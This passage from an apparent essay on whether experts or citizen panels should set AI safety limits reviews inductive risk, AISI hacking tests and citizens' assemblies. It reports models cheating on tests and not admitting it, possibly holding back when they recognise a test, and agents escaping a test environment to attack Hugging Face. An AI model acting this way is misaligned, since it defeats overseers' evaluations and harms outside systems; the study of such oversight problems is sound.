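The test itself, like the choice of formula, depends on judgments about how much mistakes matter, so a defender of experts can't treat it as purely technical. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

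Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that it arises well before a scientist reaches a conclusion. One of her examples was research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on several occasions and disagreed about which showed tumours. Classifying a borderline slide as showing a tumour risks needless regulation, while classifying it as tumour-free risks leaving people exposed to a poison.

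AI evaluators face borderline cases too. In July AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, which it defines as taking actions outside the scope of the task. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4 per cent of test runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. Those figures don't show that any of the successes on The Last Ones involved cheating, but suppose that one of Mythos Preview's three April successes did. Two evaluators could disagree about whether to count it without either making a technical mistake. One might throw it out and report 2 in 10, and the model would go on sale under an N of 2. The other might keep it, arguing that a real criminal wouldn't mind if the model broke the rules.

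Even the interval's 95 per cent confidence level is a convention about how much error to accept. Someone more afraid of being wrong could ask for 99 per cent, and the interval for 3 in 10 would then run from about 4 to 74 per cent.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, gave the classic reply in 1956. He argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. On this view, an evaluator would publish the score, the interval and the conditions of the test, and leave N to the citizens. Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the probability is correct. Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) defended Jeffrey's reply on the grounds that scientists can hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably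 doubt them.

AISI often qualifies its results. In April it said that its simulated networks lacked active defenders, that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A citizen who reads these caveats knows roughly how far to trust the score.

The reply works for the biggest value judgment, where to set N, but less well for the many small ones. In a later AISI test, a typical run by one model used 73 million tokens, the fragments of text in which models read and write. No citizen will read that much, so somebody has to summarise it and decide which oddities to mention. The best remedy is probably for evaluators to publish the score under each reasonable way of counting, for example 3 in 10, or 2 in 10 without the doubtful run. If all the scores fall on the same side of N, the evaluator's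 values made no difference to the result. If they fall on different sides, the citizens should decide which way of counting to use.

### How far the experts agree

Jeffrey's reply also assumes that experts have a single probability to report, but for a rare disaster they may have dozens. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median forecast for high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. When the organisers asked about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the median was 2116. Between 38 and 51 per cent of the respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

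That survey is three years old, and it asked about advanced AI in general rather than the release of one model. Still, if the threshold for halting were 10 per cent, a panel drawn at random from those researchers would have split roughly evenly.

More recent evidence doesn't suggest that experts now agree. AISI notes that some experts expect further scaling of today's language models to be enough for artificial general intelligence, while others think it will take a fundamentally new approach. For its report on the limits of current systems, AISI mostly interviewed people in the first group, and it warned readers not to treat their views as the full range of expert opinion. Whoever picks the experts can therefore determine much of what those experts will say, even when they choose honestly.

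Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months, which means nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which means growing almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest simulated network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model solved the network the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive.

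AISI's guess is still better than a citizen's. AISI noticed its errors and published them, whereas someone who had never measured anything would have had no estimate to correct. But a panel whose members give probabilities of 1 and 10 per cent can't claim that its N follows from expertise. It should report both figures, and somebody else has to decide how to act when the experts disagree.

### Who pays the experts

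Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. These figures are some years old and don't count academics who take industry grants or hope for industry jobs, so they don't show how many of today's safety experts depend on the companies. But they suggest that a regulator who excluded everyone with ties to industry would lose much of the available knowledge.

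Government testers are more independent, though not completely so. AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration, and it has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A tester that relies on a company's goodwill for early access to its models has some reason not to offend that company. AISI's publications about these companies' models give little sign that it has held back, but a law guaranteeing access would remove the temptation.

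Companies also help to choose what the tests measure. In July Anthropic announced a shared benchmark for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safety filters. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Anthropic was developing it with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners, and the benchmark would focus on a jailbreak's impact rather than simply on whether one is possible. That may well be a better measure, since a jailbreak that produces only a rude poem does little harm. But a model could then have many jailbreaks and still score well, and the companies deciding how to weigh impact want to sell their models.

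Experts outside the industry have interests too. A researcher whose grants come from people worried about catastrophe may find it awkward to report that a model is harmless. Viehoff's warning about biased companies choosing lenient experts therefore applies to anyone with a strong stake in the answer. A rival laboratory can catch a biased tester by rerunning ten simulated attacks, but that would not reveal bias in a judgment that real attacks would succeed a tenth as often.

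### Tests that the models outgrow

By May, AISI's narrower hacking tasks had become too easy. Only six would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had to cap the number of tokens a model could use, because without the cap success rates were too high for it to measure anything.

AISI therefore built harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI planted no route into it and gave it much stronger defences. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished.

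On these results, both Astra models would fail the test and GPT-5.6 Sol would pass at any N from 0 to 9. It would be pointless for the first engineer and the nurse to argue about N, and they would have to argue about whether Zero Energy was the right test. If a legislature let citizens choose N but left the choice of test entirely to experts, the citizens' choice might have no effect on which models pass.

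The December result is also hard to interpret outside the laboratory. AISI calls it a floor on the models' abilities, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports, and bigger budgets or human help could improve their performance. But the task was easier than a real attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a setup mistake let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to shield. The score could therefore understate what the models can do and still overstate what criminals could do with them.

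Other evaluators can describe the same model quite differently. Irregular, a firm that also tests models' hacking skills, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". That need not contradict AISI's result, since the two evaluations used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. But a citizen who heard only Irregular's summary would get a very different impression of the danger from one who heard only AISI's.

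Experts can still tell which of two models is the better hacker, though they have more trouble telling how good the best one is. Zero Energy separated the Astra models from their predecessor very clearly. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100 per cent of the time at simulated network attacks but only 52 per cent of the time at evasion, so some tests can still register improvement.

### Overseers of comparable ability

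Rost argues that there could be a much more fundamental problem, because theories of government rest on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rawls wanted citizens to be able to follow the reasons for a law. Raz's service conception requires that people be able to tell whether an authority has served them well. Neither is possible if the authority thinks in ways that no human can follow.

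Rost uses the central bank as an example of a system that works. Its economists know only modestly more than the legislators who oversee them. If the bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor, and if her answers are poor, they can replace her. Each check works even when another fails. He argues that with a vastly more capable agent the checks would fail together, because explaining, questioning and punishing all depend on the overseers' ability to judge what the agent has done.

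Rost is writing about a superintelligent AI that holds public authority. A regulator of today's AI companies is in a better position, because it can fine a company or order it to switch off a model without understanding how the model works, and the managers it questions are human.

Some of the argument still applies, because the regulator has to judge the models. AISI reports that models already outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and at solving problems in laboratory work. Oversight is still possible, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. In Zero Energy, the model had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password. An evaluator who could not have broken in can see at once whether the model succeeded.

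Checking that a model lacks an ability is much harder than checking that it has one. A model that fails a test might be incapable, or it might have recognised the test and held back, and an evaluator less able than the model may not be able to tell which. AISI also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might decline.

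If they are right to, the premise that only experts can judge safety rules becomes weaker. The engineer's advantage over the nurse is that he understands the model, and that advantage shrinks if he can't follow its reasoning either. He would still build better tests than she could. But at some point he would have to tell her that he doesn't know what the model can do, and his training doesn't equip him to decide whether that is a reason to halt it.

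### What only the experts can do

Experts should have the final word on whether the simulated network works as designed, how many attempts succeeded, how wide the interval is and how often each N would release a model with a given success rate. A citizens' assembly that voted to narrow the interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts would be wrong. Experts should also estimate how much of a score carries over to the real world, provided they publish the range of their estimates and let outside experts challenge it.

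The settings of the test are harder to assign. Like the choice to leave the safety filters on or off, the token budget decides which attacker the test represents, since a larger budget stands for a richer one. An engineer can explain what each setting measures and what each budget would buy. But whether a hospital should be safe from a bored teenager or from a well-funded gang is a question about how much protection its patients are owed, and the nurse can answer it once she knows what the settings mean. (Whether ordinary citizens do learn such things is a matter for the evidence on real panels.)

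The remaining questions are which harm to prevent, how to weigh it against the drawbacks of delay, whether to use the formula or precaution, and who bears the burden of proof when tests can't settle the matter. Experts may have well-informed views on all of these, but skill at testing models doesn't give an engineer's view on any of them more weight than the nurse's.

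## How citizen panels perform and whether the public accepts them

In 1976 a group of residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to learn what the possible settings of a laboratory safety rule meant and then say how strict the rule should be. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work, which used a new technique for splicing DNA from one organism into another. Biologists disagreed about the risk, with Nobel prize winners on both sides. Some feared that an altered microbe would escape and make people ill, while others thought the danger was slight.

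### A lay board sets a laboratory limit

The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by three months. It also asked for a review board. Sullivan (1976), the city manager who picked the board's members, told the council he had left out geneticists because the dispute was among scientists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who were still undecided. He also rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals.

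Sullivan appointed a nurse, a nun from a local hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, and four others. None of them did research in biology, though several worked in health. He chose them himself, so the case is evidence about lay people and only indirectly about panels chosen by lot.

The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Cambridge Day (2026) describes members running the board like a jury, meeting twice a week for four months to hear both sides. The members unanimously agreed that the research could go ahead under National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines and some extra conditions of their own.

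The federal guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they contained microbes, and Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory, with limited access, sterilisation equipment and special waste disposal. The board's most important condition was technical, requiring every P3 experiment to use host bacteria graded at least "EK2" on a separate scale for the microbes themselves. EK2 strains rarely survive outside a laboratory, so an escaped microbe would probably die.

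Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reported the experts' reactions to this. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the rules were strict enough for P4 experiments. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who by then chaired the board, explained that members feared officials might downgrade some P4 experiments to P3, and wanted one more precaution that would be only a small burden on researchers. The idea came from a University of Michigan study.

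This is very close to choosing N. Experts had built the scales, and the lay members decided where on them to set the city's limit. They chose a stricter limit than the federal government had, for a reason an expert could understand even if he thought the extra strictness unnecessary.

The board could only make recommendations, and its conditions became binding on February 7, 1977, when the Cambridge city council voted 9–0 for *Ordinance No. 874* (1977). The ordinance banned experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2, set a fine of $200 a day, and let the health commissioner close laboratories that broke the rules. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had wanted to ban the research, also voted for it. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported at the time that the council had adopted all eight of the board's recommendations, although a later account in the newspaper says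 "almost all".

The arrangement lasted, and in 1980 the council revived the board to look at commercial manufacture (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) required anyone using the technique to have a permit, renewed every year, and required each institution's safety committee to include someone from the surrounding community. Eight other cities and two states passed similar laws, according to Cambridge Day, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, thinks the rules helped attract the industry. He has an interest in thinking so, but the rules clearly didn't drive the industry away.

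It is harder to say whether the board was right. Nobody has traced a public health crisis to recombinant DNA research in Cambridge or anywhere else, so the extra condition may have prevented nothing. The geneticist George Church, who was at Harvard at the time, complains that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored people who might misuse DNA on purpose. But he was criticizing the whole debate, and scientists had dominated the testimony. The episode still shows that people without research training can learn enough in about 100 hours to set a technical limit that experts on both sides respect.

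### What people learn in a weekend

One good board might have been lucky in its members. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) count more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar processes worldwide, and cite research suggesting that these produce well-reasoned recommendations and reduce polarisation. They belong to or work with an organisation that promotes assemblies, so the measurements are worth checking.

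The best evidence on how citizen panels perform comes from deliberative polls, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite it to a weekend of discussion. Participants get balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups and question experts from opposing sides, then answer the same survey again. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first such poll, in which about 300 people met in Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime. By the end they knew more facts about the subject, and the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime had fallen from 57 to 38 per cent.

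Electricity companies in Texas ran eight deliberative polls of their customers between 1996 and 1998. The share willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent on average. That question resembles the choice of N more than the one about prisons does, because it asks how much of one good thing people would give up for another. (Saying that you would pay more is easier than paying, of course.)

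People might change their answers over a weekend for reasons other than the discussion, such as something in the news. To test this, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 500 American voters who deliberated with a group who only answered the questions. Those who deliberated moved closer to the other party's supporters on many policies and disliked those supporters less, so the discussion itself seems to have had an effect.

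*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, that is more useful for judging what might happen with AI. Participants discussed the expansion of the local airport and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. Half began with the airport and half with taxes, so the researchers could separate the effect of discussing a subject from the effect of merely attending. Discussion hardly changed views on the airport, which residents had been arguing about for years, but changed views on tax sharing much more.

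Hardly anyone has a settled opinion on how often a dangerous model may pass a hacking test. If New Haven is a guide, a briefing would change people's views on that question considerably. That is good if the briefing is sound, but a rise in factual knowledge wouldn't reveal whether it was slanted.

These polls show that ordinary people learn and reconsider. None of them asked people to set a safety limit that someone could later check against events, so they don't show whether ordinary people would choose a better N than a panel of engineers. That question is also partly about values, which can't be checked against a set of correct answers.

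### What happened to the French proposals

In France, President Emmanuel Macron gave a bigger task to the Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose 150 members were chosen by lot. He asked them how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. They met from October 2019 to June 2020 and made 149 proposals, which Macron had promised to submit "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or his ministers.

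He rejected three straight away, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends. Many others became law in a weaker form, with changes to some of the numbers.

| Rule | The convention's threshold | The threshold in law |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on domestic flights where a train is available | Train journey under 4 hours | Train journey under 2½ hours |
| Extra tax on heavy cars | Over 1,400 kg | Over 1,800 kg |

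The thresholds in both rules make them weaker than they sound. The flight ban covered only a handful of routes. Macron also promised a referendum on putting environmental protection into the constitution, but it never took place because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording. When the convention's members met again in February 2021, they graded the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10.

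The government's defenders can fairly say that elected politicians had to weigh drawbacks the convention hadn't, and that 150 people shouldn't be able to impose a speed limit on 67 million. But if so, Macron shouldn't have promised to remove the filter. An assembly on AI that could only advise would run the same risk. A government could accept its recommendation that models which attack hospitals must come off the market, say it had listened to the people, and then raise N from 1 to 6.

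### Panels on AI

Several organisations have run structured public consultations on AI. None was legally binding or set a safety threshold for a frontier model.

| | Who took part | Subject | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 people chosen by weighted lottery | Jobs, education, copyright, the role of the state | Proposals to politicians and society, which they may ignore |
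| Meta's community forums, 2022–2024 | Nearly 6,500 people in 2022, and over 1,000 in each of the next two | Harassment in virtual reality; how chatbots should behave | Advice to Meta, which kept the decisions |
| Public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Values for a chatbot | Anthropic trained an experimental model on it |

The Swiss assembly came closest to the standard model. The AI centre of EPFL, a federal university in Lausanne, organised it and describes the process in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The centre wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and received 734 survey responses. Of those respondents, 177 were willing to attend for four days. These volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right, and the final draw only partly corrected this.

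On the first weekend in November, the 40 members heard from experts and two members of parliament and chose the issues that mattered most to them. Two weeks later they reduced these to five, drafted proposals in groups and voted on the final wording. The report gives the total as 20 proposals, but its English translation lists 19. Members wanted a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit whether AI users follow good practice.

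In the survey, 81 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, and 63 per cent about AI systems becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly proposed a task force on cybercrime and asked in its preamble for limits on how much AI systems may decide by themselves. But it didn't specify which capabilities should bar a company from releasing a model. Its four days were probably too few for that, since the Cambridge board spent 100 hours on a narrower question.

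A critic could also question the choice of teacher. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL centre, gave the main introduction to AI, and the members later asked for secure funding for AI research, listing EPFL first among their examples. On average, they also left with a more favourable view of AI. People often warm to a useful tool once they understand it, so the briefing was not necessarily slanted. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but members who had heard only a slanted briefing might rate it just as highly. A second group with different teachers would have been a better check than these ratings.

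Meta ran much larger forums online with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Landemore recounts that the first, in 2022, brought together people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. The next two were about generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with their users and how long companies should keep data. Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, says in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that it has since grown into a consortium of several companies. The forums show that deliberation can work on a large scale and across many languages. But Meta chose the questions, and it asked how its products should behave, not whether it should be allowed to release them.

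The public constitution came from voting, without deliberation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's statements, using software that groups people by how they vote and identifies statements every group supports. Roughly half of the resulting ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. A model trained on the public version performed about as well as one trained on the staff version and showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle from the project, on disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

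The method suits broad values better than thresholds because it drops statements that groups disagree about. It left out a statement that the common good should come before individual liberty, and also one that said the reverse. Everybody might support "AI should not help criminals attack hospitals", but if one group wanted N at 0 and another wanted it at 3, the software would drop both numbers, even though a safety rule must include one.

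These projects have had little influence on the companies that ran them. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote Anthropic's new constitution of January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts but none from the wider public. She also advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to try out ways of gathering public input, and says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. Landemore wants more assemblies, so she isn't neutral, but the companies are free to rebut her.

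### Accepting a decision one dislikes

Even if an assembly chose well, people might not accept its choice. Political scientists test this by describing a decision to a sample of the public. They tell some respondents that politicians made it and others that experts or ordinary citizens did, and they also vary what was decided. The most informative answers come from people who dislike the outcome, since people readily accept decisions they already wanted.

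In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) ran many experiments and concluded that whether people get the outcome they want affects their acceptance of a decision far more than how it was made. In a hypothetical example, people rate their willingness to accept a rule from 0 to 10. Getting their way adds 3 points, while having their favourite kind of body decide adds only half a point. The losing side would then be much less willing to accept the rule than the winning side, whichever body set it.

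Procedures still make some difference. Arnesen and Peters (2018) found in *The Legitimacy of Representation* that Norwegians were more willing to accept a decision from people like themselves, and also from people with expertise in the subject. Citizens who have spent months on a panel learning about hacking tests might combine some of an assembly's likeness to the public with some of an expert panel's knowledge, but the public may no longer see them as people like themselves.

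Germann, Marien and Muradova found in *Scaling Up?* that involving an assembly could make a decision seem more legitimate, but only if politicians followed its recommendations. If so, the French government may have been worse off consulting its citizens and then changing the numbers they proposed than not consulting them at all.

That seems to be an argument for making assemblies binding, but the public doesn't necessarily want that. In *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?*, Goldberg and Bächtiger asked 2,039 Germans to judge the legitimacy of imaginary citizens' forums from descriptions. Respondents were wary of giving the forums much power. They preferred forums that had many members, reached clear majorities, and came to conclusions the respondents agreed with.

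Referendum results, like the experiments, suggest that an assembly's backing isn't enough to win approval for a proposal that people dislike. In 2018, 66 per cent of Irish voters supported lifting the constitutional ban on abortion, as a citizens' assembly had recommended. In 2024 they heavily rejected two amendments on the family and care. Another assembly had studied the subject, but the government had changed the assembly's wording. In British Columbia in 2005, 58 per cent voted for an electoral system that an assembly had designed, just short of the 60 per cent the law required.

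Supporters sometimes make larger claims for public participation. Rose reports Audrey Tang's finding that trust in Taiwan's government rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 after a series of digital reforms. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and did unusually well in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and either could explain much of the rise.

### Whom people want to set AI rules

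Polls suggest that most people want someone other than the companies to have binding power over AI. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2025) found that 88 per cent of people in Britain think it is important that the government or regulators can stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. Only 6 per cent of the Swiss respondents thought technology companies should have the main responsibility for governing AI.

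There is less agreement about who should have it instead. The Swiss respondents answered as follows.

| Who should have primary responsibility for governing AI? | Share |
|---|---|
| The Swiss government | 31% |
| Don't know | 27% |
| Independent bodies, such as NGOs and expert committees | 17% |
| The European Union | 8% |
| International organisations | 7% |
| Technology companies | 6% |

The same people ranked institutions differently when asked whom they trusted to develop and use AI responsibly. Universities and research institutes came first, with 57 per cent expressing high trust, ahead of the Swiss authorities with 42 per cent. Many therefore trust academics more than officials but would still rather have officials in charge. But only about a tenth of those invited answered the survey, and the organisers think the technical subject put some people off.

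Trust in the federal government is low in the United States, and Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the government or the industry to deal with guardrails for AI. Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (2025) asked separately about safety testing and rule-making, which most polls combine. For testing AI systems, 72 per cent chose independent experts and 48 per cent the government (people could choose more than one). For making the rules for AI companies, 54 per cent chose the government and 53 per cent thought the companies should agree on a shared set of rules.

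The first Gallup question is about whether the hacking test works and how often the model succeeded. The second is closer to the choice of N. We can't infer whom people would trust with the second from their preference for independent experts on the first, and the nurse could easily be among the 72 per cent.

Pollsters also ask about "independent experts" without mentioning their employers, grants or failed forecasts, so people compare an ideal group with politicians they have watched for years. Support for the experts might be lower if pollsters mentioned how many work for AI companies. Citizens' assemblies weren't among the answers to any of these questions, so the figures can't show that people prefer experts to a panel chosen by lot.

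### Why a majority doesn't settle the test

If a better poll found that 80 per cent of the public would let a panel of AI experts choose N, it would show that most people see the panel as legitimate. That wouldn't satisfy the acceptability test, because a minority viewpoint can still be qualified. If the nurse is among the other 20 per cent, she can still ask why these experts may decide how much danger her hospital faces. Likewise, in Estlund's religious example, it would make no difference if 80 per cent of the population shared the true religion.

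Majority rejection wouldn't settle it either. If 80 per cent rejected a citizens' assembly because some of its members belonged to a despised minority, their objection would carry no weight, however many people shared it, because the test depends on the grounds for objecting. A survey that asked for reasons would help a little more. It could show that real people hold an objection philosophers had imagined, but somebody would still have to argue about whether it was a good one.

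Public acceptance of rule-makers matters for compliance. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and found that those who thought the authorities legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, regardless of how much they feared punishment. But a frontier safety rule binds only a few companies, so most people have nothing to obey. They can still affect whether the rule lasts. If voters think a limit was set by people who had no right to set it, a company that wants it repealed will find legislators willing to help. Users can also get round the rule by downloading an open-weight model that no regulator has approved, and employees who respect the rule are more likely to report a breach.

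Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that a body with more public support might have better options than a panel of wiser experts. The experiments suggest that this advantage is real but small, because support depends so much on the outcome. If the public wants the model and the rule halts it, a citizens' assembly will face public anger, just as an expert panel would.

### If the public prefers experts

If people who understood the alternatives still wanted experts to decide, that would be awkward for supporters of sortition. Supporters could answer that the public would think differently after deliberating, and they may be right. But giving an assembly power for that reason would repeat the expert/boss fallacy, by assuming that people chosen by lottery have the right to decide because they have deliberated.

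A poll showing that the public prefers experts doesn't give experts the authority to set binding rules either. Polls have no legal force, respondents don't know they are authorising anything, and next year's results may differ.

The preference does give an elected legislature a good reason to delegate to an expert agency, provided it limits the experts to work the public trusts them to do.

An assembly might well recommend the same thing. The Swiss members wanted a federal office, pools of experts to advise the public, and commissions in which politicians, experts and citizens would jointly guide and assess the national strategy. Before anyone concludes that the public wants experts to choose N, pollsters should ask separately who should run the test and who should decide how often a dangerous model may pass it. They should also include a citizens' assembly among the answers and say who would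 pay each group.

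## How speed, secrecy and national borders limit each kind of body

A joint commission like the one the Swiss assembly wanted could choose a country's limits on risk, but it could have done little in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers.

### Days, months and years

During a test, the agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. On July 20, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

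The episode lasted nine days from the first attack to containment, less than the 15 days California normally gives developers to report an incident. An official with the power to suspend models couldn't have done much before July 20, because she wouldn't have known whose agents to stop.

Other bodies have worked at very different speeds.

| From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack begins, July 11, 2026 | Disclosure, July 16 | 5 days |
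| Disclosure, July 16, 2026 | OpenAI moves to contain its agents, July 20 | 4 days |
| Second 737 MAX crash, March 10, 2019 | American regulator grounds the aircraft, March 13 | 3 days |
| Cambridge moratorium on DNA research, July 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, February 1977 | 7 months |
| French climate convention's first session, October 2019 | Its final session on the proposals, June 2020 | Over 8 months |
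| California's veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Signing of SB 53, September 2025 | 12 months |
| Proposal for the EU AI Act, April 2021 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | Over 5 years |

The American aviation regulator could ground the 737 MAX in three days because a statute already gave it the power, though many other countries had grounded the aircraft by then. Congress took another 21 months to change the law on certification. Agencies are also slow when they have to write a new rule. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average.

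Congress would struggle to pass a strong AI statute quickly even after November's elections. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 House seats. If they all vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, which blocks a bill by prolonging debate. But overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects an override to be pretty hard unless Congress weakens the bill.

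An assembly spends much of its time recruiting members and waiting between meetings. The French convention met for only seven long weekends in eight months. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking task that a model can complete would more than triple in that time, so a value of N that members chose at the start might be useless by the end. Their views on how much danger a hospital should accept would probably last longer. A standing panel would be quicker to consult than a new one, and Frazier's two-year council could work this way. Landemore accepts that a proper series of in-person assemblies for the whole world would take years, so she wants to start with an online consultation.

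### What can be settled beforehand

Many of the decisions needed in July could have been made in June. A legislature could have required any company whose agents enter an outside system without permission to shut them down within an hour. It could also have said who may order a shutdown and how long the order lasts without renewal, and required the company to show that the agents are under control before restarting them. An assembly could have helped set those limits, as *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes.

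Nobody could have determined in June whose agents were attacking Hugging Face, or whether shutting them down would also cut off a hospital that relied on the same model. Making those judgments requires people who can read computer logs at night, and an expert agency is much more likely to employ them than a legislature or an assembly is.

Dangers that nobody has imagined are harder to prepare for. The invented rule halts only *deployment*, so it wouldn't have stopped the July agents, which did their damage during a test, whatever the value of N. Lawmakers can allow for surprises by letting an official suspend any AI system that she reasonably believes is causing serious harm. But the wider her power, the more she decides during the emergency instead of others deciding beforehand. Her order should therefore lapse after a few days unless a body with a better claim to decide renews it.

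In 1976, a lay review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, could take its time because the elected city council had already stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments. The halt delayed Harvard's biologists by half a year.

### Evidence that cannot be published

Reviewers of a suspension need to know the reasons for it, but some of those reasons are dangerous to publish. AISI can safely report that a model broke into a network in six of ten attempts, but not the commands the model typed if they would also work against a real hospital with the same software flaw. Publishing a test can spoil it too, because later models may learn the answers in training and score well without being any more capable. Companies also have trade secrets, although they have an obvious interest in exaggerating how much must stay secret.

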